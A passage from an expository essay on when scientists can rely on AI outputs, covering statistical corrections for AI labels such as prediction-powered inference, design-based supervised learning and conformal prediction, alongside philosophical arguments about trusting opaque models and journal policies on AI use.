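| 500 human labels alone | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Basic PPI | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| Weighted PPI | 1.07 | 1.06 |

In the first case, basic PPI halves the standard error, which would otherwise require four times as many human labels. In the second case, it gives a slightly larger standard error than the human labels alone. The differences between human and AI labels have a variance of 0.094, compared with 0.090 for the human labels, so the correction adds more noise than the AI labels remove. The AI's 90% accuracy in this case is also no better than that of a program that labeled every post negative.

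Angelopoulos and colleagues prevent this loss by giving the AI labels a weight, λ:

estimate = mean human label + λ × (mean AI label on unchecked items − mean AI label on checked items)

With λ = 1 this is basic PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the AI labels. Any fixed weight gives the right answer on average, because the two AI means estimate the same quantity and their difference averages to zero. The weight therefore affects only the standard error, which is smallest when:

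λ = covariance of human and AI labels / ((1 + n/N) × variance of AI labels)

Here n is the number of checked items and N is the number of unchecked ones. In the second case, the covariance is 0.072 and the variance of the AI labels is 0.148, so λ is about 0.46. The standard error falls to 1.06 points, about what 800 human labels alone would give. The AI labels do improve the estimate, but basic PPI gave them too much weight.

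The proof that weighting never does worse than human labels alone applies to large samples. In a real study, researchers must estimate λ from the checked items, and a small sample may give a poor estimate.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues developed a closely related method, *design-based supervised learning* (DSL), for studies that relate a label to other variables, such as whether hate speech is more common among certain users. A second, simpler model learns to predict the human label from the AI label and other information about the text. Each text then receives a corrected label:

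corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being checked

The last term applies only to texts that people checked. Suppose each text has a 5% chance of being checked, and the second model predicts 0.3 for texts that are all positive (a true label of 1). An unchecked text keeps the value 0.3, while a checked one gets 0.3 + 0.7/0.05, or 14.3. This is not a meaningful label for a single text, but about one in 20 such texts is checked, so the average is (14.3 + 19 × 0.3)/20 = 1, which is correct. The researcher uses these corrected labels in the statistical analysis in place of the true ones.

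The second model can be wrong without biasing the result, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance of being checked and that chance is never zero. Egami and colleagues train the model on one part of the checked texts and apply it to another, so that it doesn't just repeat labels it has seen. If every text has the same chance of being checked and the model's prediction is just the AI label, the average corrected label equals the basic PPI estimate. DSL also allows unequal chances, so a researcher could check 20% of flagged posts and 2% of the others if the formula uses those percentages.

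Egami and colleagues tested DSL on sets of about 500 texts, each with 100 human labels. The AI labels came from Flan-UL2, an older open language model. The table shows three of the tasks, where the aim was to estimate how common each category was. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value, so it should be close to 95%.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Coverage, AI labels alone | Coverage, DSL | Typical error, human labels alone | Typical error, DSL |
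|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Emotion | 70% | 67.2% | 94.0% | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Hate speech | 36% | 17.4% | 94.1% | 3.7 points | 3.6 points |

The correction worked even for the very inaccurate hate speech labels, but those labels added almost no precision beyond what the 100 human labels gave. For misinformation, the AI labels improved the estimate about as much as 35 extra human labels would have. The estimate is valid because the sample is random, and a better model makes it more precise.

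### Tests with newer language models

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared basic forms of both methods in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025). They used four collections of text, labeled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 and the older model BERT. For each collection, they related the label to four other variables and measured how far each method's result was from the result based on expert labels for every text.

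On average, PPI gave more accurate estimates than the same number of expert labels alone, and DSL was more accurate still at almost every sample size. However, on a collection of misinformation texts, DSL was less accurate than expert labels alone at every sample size. The team ruled out several technical causes and found no property of the data that would have predicted the failure. PPI's gains were smaller but more consistent, so it may be the safer choice for a researcher who can't test both. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the experiments started at that number. Egami and colleagues managed with 100, but they were estimating how common a category is, which takes less data than estimating several relationships at once.

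The tests by Baumann and colleagues were less encouraging, because DSL and a similar correction raised the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. Much of this increase probably occurs because an accurate margin of error is wider. In the earlier example, weighted PPI had a standard error of 1.06 points for one group. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a study would detect a true difference of 3 points only about half the time. Researchers can calculate the chance of detecting a difference before they start labelling, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for this.

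The corrections also don't stop a researcher from trying many prompts and reporting only the significant result. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they test.

### When the checked sample is not random

All these corrections assume that errors in the checked sample represent errors in the rest. Suppose a researcher checks only the 18% of posts that the classifier flagged. Half of the flags are wrong, so the mean difference between human and AI labels is −50 points. Basic PPI would then estimate the share as 18% − 50% = −32%, which is impossible. Applying the correction only to flagged posts gives 9%, which looks plausible but is still too low, because the classifier failed to flag relevant posts that make up 1% of the total, and those had no chance of being checked.

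Less obvious choices cause the same problem. If the researcher checks the 500 oldest posts, and false alarms are rarer among them, the mean difference might be −2 points instead of −8. The estimate would be 16%, and nothing in the checked sample would show that it was wrong. For the same reason, a sample from last year's posts can't correct labels for this year's if the posts have changed.

Baumann and colleagues note that several papers suggest checking the texts a model is least confident about. This can make good use of people's time, but confident mistakes never enter the sample unless the researcher also gives every other text some known chance of being checked. The researcher must then weight the results accordingly.

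Adjusting the prompt can also bias the error rate measured on a random sample. If a researcher rewrites the prompt until the model does well on the checked posts, the model will probably have a lower error rate on those posts than on the rest. Researchers can avoid this by developing the prompt on a separate set of labeled posts.

### When the human labels are wrong

The corrections replace the model's errors with those of the people who check its outputs. If the checkers overlook one in five hateful posts and make no other mistakes, the study will estimate a true share of 10% as 8%, however many posts they check.

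Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the DSL correction twice. A model labels every text, ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert decides the correct label for a random part of that sample. Chew and Williams use the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the model's.

They tested the method on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and on simulated data with 50,000 items, about 10% of them labeled by coders. The confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. When the coders' labels were informative, the typical error was 10 to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. The expert must review some texts on which the coders agree, as well as those on which they disagree, because two coders can make the same mistake. For subjective categories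 such as hostility, the method estimates what the expert would decide, so its results are only as meaningful as the expert's rules.

### How many outputs to check

Researchers sometimes only need to show that errors are rare, for example in a list of references or a table of extracted data. If they check n random outputs and find no error, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the error rate:

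upper limit with 95% confidence ≈ 3/n

The rule follows from the chance of finding no error by luck. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability that 300 random outputs would all be correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if 300 checks find no error, the true rate is unlikely to be above 1%. With one error among the 300, this limit rises to about 1.6%, and with two, to about 2.1%.

The 1% limit after 300 clean checks barely depends on the size of the whole collection, as long as the collection is much larger than the sample. But in a collection of 10,000 references, a 1% error rate still means 100 wrong ones. The limit applies only to the collection as a whole. If 2% of the references are to books, a sample of 300 will include only about six of them, and finding no error in those six shows only that the error rate for books is probably below 39%. The limit is also valid only if the checker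 recognises every error. If the checker overlooks half of them, the limit after 300 clean checks is about 2% instead of 1%.

### Limits on errors in single outputs

PPI and DSL correct averages but do not make individual labels more reliable. *Conformal prediction* addresses individual outputs by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the technique makes no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

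Suppose a model gives each post a probability of being hostile, neutral or friendly, and a researcher has 99 posts with known labels. The researcher lists the probability the model gave each post's correct label and finds the tenth lowest, say 30%. For a new post, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 55% to hostile, 35% to neutral and 10% to friendly, the set is "hostile or neutral".

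The right label will be in the set at least 90% of the time. If the new post comes from the same source as the 99 others, the probability assigned to its right label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It falls below the cutoff only if it is among the lowest ten. This argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the 100 posts is equally likely. Random draws from one source satisfy this requirement, but distribution shift usually violates it.

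The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the model's sets will be large, and a set that contains all three labels is of no use to the researcher. The 90% is also an average over posts. If a fifth of posts were sarcastic, the sets could contain the right label for only 60% of those and 97.5% of the rest, and the average would still be 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, without further assumptions about the data, no such method can usefully guarantee the same coverage for every individual input.

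## When is a scientist justified in relying on an AI output?

Scientists often have to decide whether to believe a single AI output that nobody has checked, such as the predicted structure of a protein that no laboratory has examined. With a conventional model, they could study the equations and judge whether these apply to the new case. With access to a neural network, they can read its parameters, but nobody can tell from billions of numbers what rule the network follows. Philosophers call such a model *opaque*. The only obvious reason to believe its output is that earlier outputs were right. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, calls such reasons "brute inductive considerations", and Rathkopf calls the strategy of relying on them *brute inductivism*.

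### Why a track record may not carry over

Duede considers two track records. The record of deep learning as a whole is of little use, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a model have failed. A particular model's record on a test set is better evidence, but it covers only data like the test data, and researchers usually want to know about cases that nobody has measured.

One of Duede's reasons for doubt is underspecification, where models with the same test score can behave differently in new conditions. Another is that many real quantities have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 1,000 cases and then uses it on 100,000. If the cases follow a bell curve, the most extreme one in the test will be about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and the most extreme one in use about 4.3. If instead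 the chance that a case is larger than x is 1/x, the largest case will be around 1,000 in the test and around 100,000 in use, or about 100 times as large. Scientists might be able to judge whether the model would still work on such extreme cases if they could see what it had learned, but the model is opaque.

Other sciences use theory to extend their results to new cases. Timothy Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the gravity we measure on Earth also keeps the Moon in orbit, while deep learning has few theories that extend so far.

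A track record can still support belief about similar cases. Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by Buijsman that a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances close to the present ones. But it is hard to say what counts as close for an opaque model. The compressed picture of a space shuttle discussed earlier looked almost identical to the original to human viewers, yet the classifier labeled it a submarine.

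### Trusting a tested process

*Computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations, holds that scientists can be justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it, even if they can't see how the process works. Grote and colleagues list four safeguards that are meant to show that a process is reliable:

- formal verification and good results on standard tests
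- stable performance under varied conditions
- a history of use that meets the standards of the field
- the judgment of relevant experts

These safeguards improve on a track record alone because each can expose failures that the others miss. But Grote and colleagues note that formal guarantees are hard to obtain for deep networks. They also object that the last two safeguards assume the field already knows how to judge AI outputs. Members of a field often disagree about how to do this when it adopts AI, so the theory may assume what it was meant to provide.

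The objection is weaker where a field has an older standard that doesn't depend on the model. Crystallographers, for example, could compare AlphaFold's predictions with electron density maps. The objection is stronger where experts have only their impressions of the outputs. Grote and colleagues add that a model's accuracy doesn't show whether people make better decisions with it. In medicine, researchers would ideally test that in randomised trials of doctors who use the model.

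### Neither instrument nor expert

Scientists trust many things they can't personally check, including instruments and colleagues. Duede argues that neither kind of trust fits AI.

Some instruments work through a physical process that their users don't need to understand. In a Geiger counter, radiation sets off a cascade of electrons in a gas, which produces a measurable charge. Seventeenth-century astronomers relied on telescopes although they couldn't explain how the lenses magnified. Once they had found the conditions under which a telescope worked, they could count on the same physical process to operate whenever those conditions held. A neural network, by contrast, is a mathematical function, and no physical process ties its output directly to the thing it describes.

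Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a calculation. Scientists trust a simulation because they know which equations it solves and when the solution method is valid. They know the arithmetic of a neural network just as well, but they do not know what principles that arithmetic follows or when those principles fail.

Trust in an expert depends on reasons that somebody can examine. A physicist is justified in accepting a theorem on a mathematician's word only if someone has checked the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can inspect them. Some tools estimate how an output would change if parts of the input changed, but users must then guess what the network was responding to.

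Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on AI, but that the justification is of a new kind and may come from experiments on the models themselves.

Žliobaitė (2025) instead treats AI methods as measurement instruments that learn from data, while accepting that they challenge the usual assumptions about measurement and uncertainty. The disagreement is partly about what to call an instrument, but Duede's distinction matters in practice. Someone who has checked a mercury thermometer at 30 and 40 degrees can trust it at 37 because mercury expands smoothly, whereas a network that is right about two similar cases may still be wrong about one between them.

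His argument about experts applies less well to language models, which can write out their reasons. If a model writes a proof, a mathematician can check every step, and it doesn't matter how the model found the proof. But a model's explanation of its judgment may not describe the calculation that produced the judgment. A written reason therefore helps only if readers can verify it independently.

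### What statistics can't establish

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that no amount of successful prediction can establish a model's reliability without further assumptions. The basic problem is that infinitely many models fit any set of data. Suppose the measured points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). All of them lie on this curve, whatever the value of c:

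y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

At x = 4, the curve gives 4 + 6c, which is 4 if c = 0 and 100 if c = 16. Both values of c fit the data equally well. A scientist would choose c = 0 because it is simpler, but that preference is an assumption about the world, not a result of the measurements.

Conventional science faces the same problem, as Scorzato acknowledges. Physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before they found cases where the laws fail. But conventional models usually have few assumptions, which scientists can review, and parameters whose values must agree with evidence from other fields. Scientists also specify where these models apply in terms of measurable quantities, so they can withhold predictions outside that range. The assumptions behind a deep network include billions of parameters and details of its training, and developers rarely specify where it applies.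 Scorzato does not reject deep networks for being complex, because often no simpler model covers the same subject.

He also doubts that test results are as independent as they seem. If developers have read an article that used a test set, what they learned from it may influence their design, even if they never train on the data. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures.

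The argument is convincing for predictions about unfamiliar cases. It is weaker when researchers can sample the cases they want to know about, because the corrections described in the previous section then work for any model. Scorzato also accepts that when an output is checked separately, reliability depends on the check instead of the model.

### Who can answer for the output?

Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they can't check. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from a widely held view that this requires trust, not just reliance, and that people can trust only those who can be held accountable for their actions. A model can't be held accountable. Its developers can, but Koskinen argues that they can't take full responsibility for a process that is opaque to them as well. If so, research that uses AI includes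 a step that nobody can properly answer for.

Uwe Peters disputed this, and Koskinen defended her position in 2024. Peters replied again in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), arguing that developers can be responsible for opaque systems and that explanation tools can supply reasons that others can assess. He also points out that human science always involves some uncertainty, because any conclusion drawn from limited observations may be wrong. Demanding full transparency from AI may therefore set a higher standard than scientists apply to each other.

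Although no author can explain why a network made one particular mistake, authors can explain why they chose the model, how often it was wrong on similar cases and what they checked before publishing. Peters is right that this is a real form of responsibility. Koskinen's worry still applies to authors who can't give that account, for example because they never measured the error rate.

*Social* accounts of knowledge go further and place the justification in the scientific community. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents three claims that can't all be true:

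1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction alone isn't scientific knowledge unless someone can derive it from established principles.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque.

The paper keeps the first two and allows for opacity by using the philosopher Alexander Bird's theory that scientific knowledge belongs to a community and not just to individuals. This describes how biologists use AlphaFold well. It is less helpful to a biologist deciding whether to rely on one prediction, because other researchers can use a wrong structure in the same way as a correct one until someone tests it.

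### Corrosive hallucinations

Rathkopf asks which errors actually threaten scientific conclusions. He calls an error a *corrosive hallucination* if it meets three conditions:

- It is *substantive*, meaning that it changes a conclusion, a decision or the course of someone's reasoning.
- It is *non-strategic*, unlike a deliberate simplification such as treating gas molecules as points.
- It *resists anticipation*, because no known method identifies the conditions under which it is more or less likely.

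The third condition is close to the definition of random error used here, and the first two exclude harmless cases. Whether an error is substantive depends on how people use the output. Rathkopf's example is a website that generates pictures of cats. The pictures are misleading as evidence that particular cats exist, but they accurately show what cats look like.

He argues that two practices can neutralise corrosive hallucinations. *Theory-guided training* builds established knowledge into the model. This gives scientists a reason to trust its outputs besides its track record, because the evidence for the laws of physics and chemistry is largely independent of the training examples. *Error screening* uses confidence scores or repeated runs to flag doubtful outputs. His two cases are AlphaFold 3 and the weather model GenCast.

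Screening does help users anticipate many large errors, because these are much more common where AlphaFold's confidence is low. But users can't tell from the score which high-confidence residues are wrong, so those errors remain hard to anticipate. Screening therefore makes corrosive hallucinations rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Comparing repeated runs also doesn't reveal errors that recur in every run, such as some of the false structures AlphaFold 3 predicts in disordered proteins.

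The evidence for theory-guided training is weaker. Rathkopf says that AlphaFold 3's training penalised physically impossible structures, but Abramson and colleagues, who developed the model, say that switching to diffusion removed the need for such penalties. The model also sometimes produced molecules with the wrong handedness. However, its training data come from experiments that rely on physical theory, which supports a more modest version of Rathkopf's claim.

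Rathkopf also considers the objection, based on another paper by Duede, that AI only suggests hypotheses and that later experiments justify them. He replies that scientists and others often act on predictions before anyone can test them. For example, backcountry skiers decide whether to go out that day using a service that draws on GenCast. The prediction is useful to them only if they have some reason to believe it in advance.

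### Does this extend to general language models?

Rathkopf leaves open whether general-purpose models could become reliable in the same way. He thinks it is easier to build safeguards around a model with one task, but mentions an experimental system called Virtual Labs, in which language models propose hypotheses and criticise each other's proposals. The models then pass the results to specialised programs, and finally people run experiments. The last steps provide the stronger safeguard, because language models often make the same errors and may approve each other's mistakes.

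Commercial language models raise a further problem, because their users often don't know exactly what they are using. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, compare closed models, which return only text through a service such as ChatGPT, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They describe three problems with closed models:

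- *Versions change.* On a test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions have since disappeared, so nobody can repeat the test on them.
- *Other software affects the output.* Hidden instructions, filters and search tools may be responsible for what looks like the model's behaviour.
- *Information is missing.* Closed services rarely reveal the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers. Asking the model to state a probability doesn't solve this, because the stated number need not match the internal one.

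The table shows which research aims each kind of model can support, according to Michaelov and colleagues.

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do a task at all | Yes | Yes |
| Propose solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's performance | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes |

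Open weights don't guarantee a valid conclusion. For example, test questions may have been in the training data, which developers often keep secret.

Michaelov and colleagues discuss research that draws conclusions about models. A researcher who uses a closed model to label posts is instead drawing conclusions about the posts. She can save the labels, have people check a random sample, and correct the average, and the result stays valid even if the company withdraws the model. However, other researchers then can't apply the same model to new posts, and an error rate measured on one version may be wrong for the next.

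### How the cost of checking changes the answer

A scientist needs the least prior reason to trust an output when an experiment or a proof checker will test it anyway. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate drugs work, and a model selects 200 for testing, of which 60 work. Testing the other 140 takes time and money, but the experiments show that they don't work. Testing 200 candidates at random would have found about two working drugs. But the experiments don't reveal the 40 working drugs that the model rejected. To estimate how many it missed, researchers would also have to test some of the rejected candidates. Scorzato notes that a model's own reliability matters when users need to know how many solutions it overlooked.

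A scientist needs more justification when using the output itself as evidence, as with AI labels in a survey of posts or a predicted structure that other calculations build on, because later steps may not expose a mistake. The scientist needs an error rate measured on similar cases and a reason to think the new cases are similar. If the conclusion depends on an average over many outputs, checking a random sample of them can provide both. If a single output would change the conclusion, the scientist can remove the doubt only by checking that output.

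Authors who publish AI text that they have not read can't offer either kind of justification. Fluent, well-organised text is more likely to be right only if false claims usually look worse than true ones, and *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that generative AI removes this difference. Suppose half of all claims are true, and 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones look convincing. A convincing claim then has an 89% chance of being true. If AI makes 80% of the false claims look convincing too, that chance falls to 50%, so looking convincing is no longer evidence that a claim is true.

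*Phantom Evidence* gives an example from brain research, where scientists use diffusion models to reconstruct what a person is seeing from their brain activity. Such a model can produce a photorealistic picture even when the brain data contribute almost nothing, because it has learned what typical pictures look like.

### Institutional rules and human checks

Institutions have mostly responded by making authors responsible for everything they publish. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has advised journals not to list chatbots as authors, because they can't be responsible for the accuracy of the work. It also tells authors to review AI output carefully. A 2023 arXiv policy holds every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, including incorrect references, however the authors produced them. These rules establish who is responsible for an error, as Koskinen's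 argument requires, but they don't ensure that anyone looks for errors. The nonexistent references found in the 2026 audits suggest that many authors don't check.

Few rules cover the choice of model. Michaelov and colleagues know of only one at a research venue, under which reviewers for a group of language-technology conferences should not demand comparisons with closed models. They propose letting reviewers reject a paper that draws conclusions from a closed model without addressing the problems above.

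In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) warns that scientists have often taken signs of credibility out of context and used them for purposes they don't suit. She considers AI tools that evaluate research especially prone to this misuse. For instance, journals could automatically check that every reference in a paper exists, but this wouldn't show that the references support the paper's claims.

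Human checks also miss errors. In an experiment cited in *Phantom Evidence*, reviewers who didn't know the source of each abstract mistook 32% of the ChatGPT abstracts for genuine ones. This is only indirect evidence, because the reviewers were judging where a text came from rather than whether it was true, and the model is now old. The data extraction trial described earlier is more relevant, because errors remained after people had checked the AI's work, though slightly fewer than when people worked alone. The reference audits measured only errors that reached publication, so they can't distinguish errors that authors missed when checking from errors they never checked for.

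Researchers can measure how well they catch errors by planting known ones among the outputs. If a checker finds 35 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%. If the same checker finds 14 real errors, there were probably about 20, so about six remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones.
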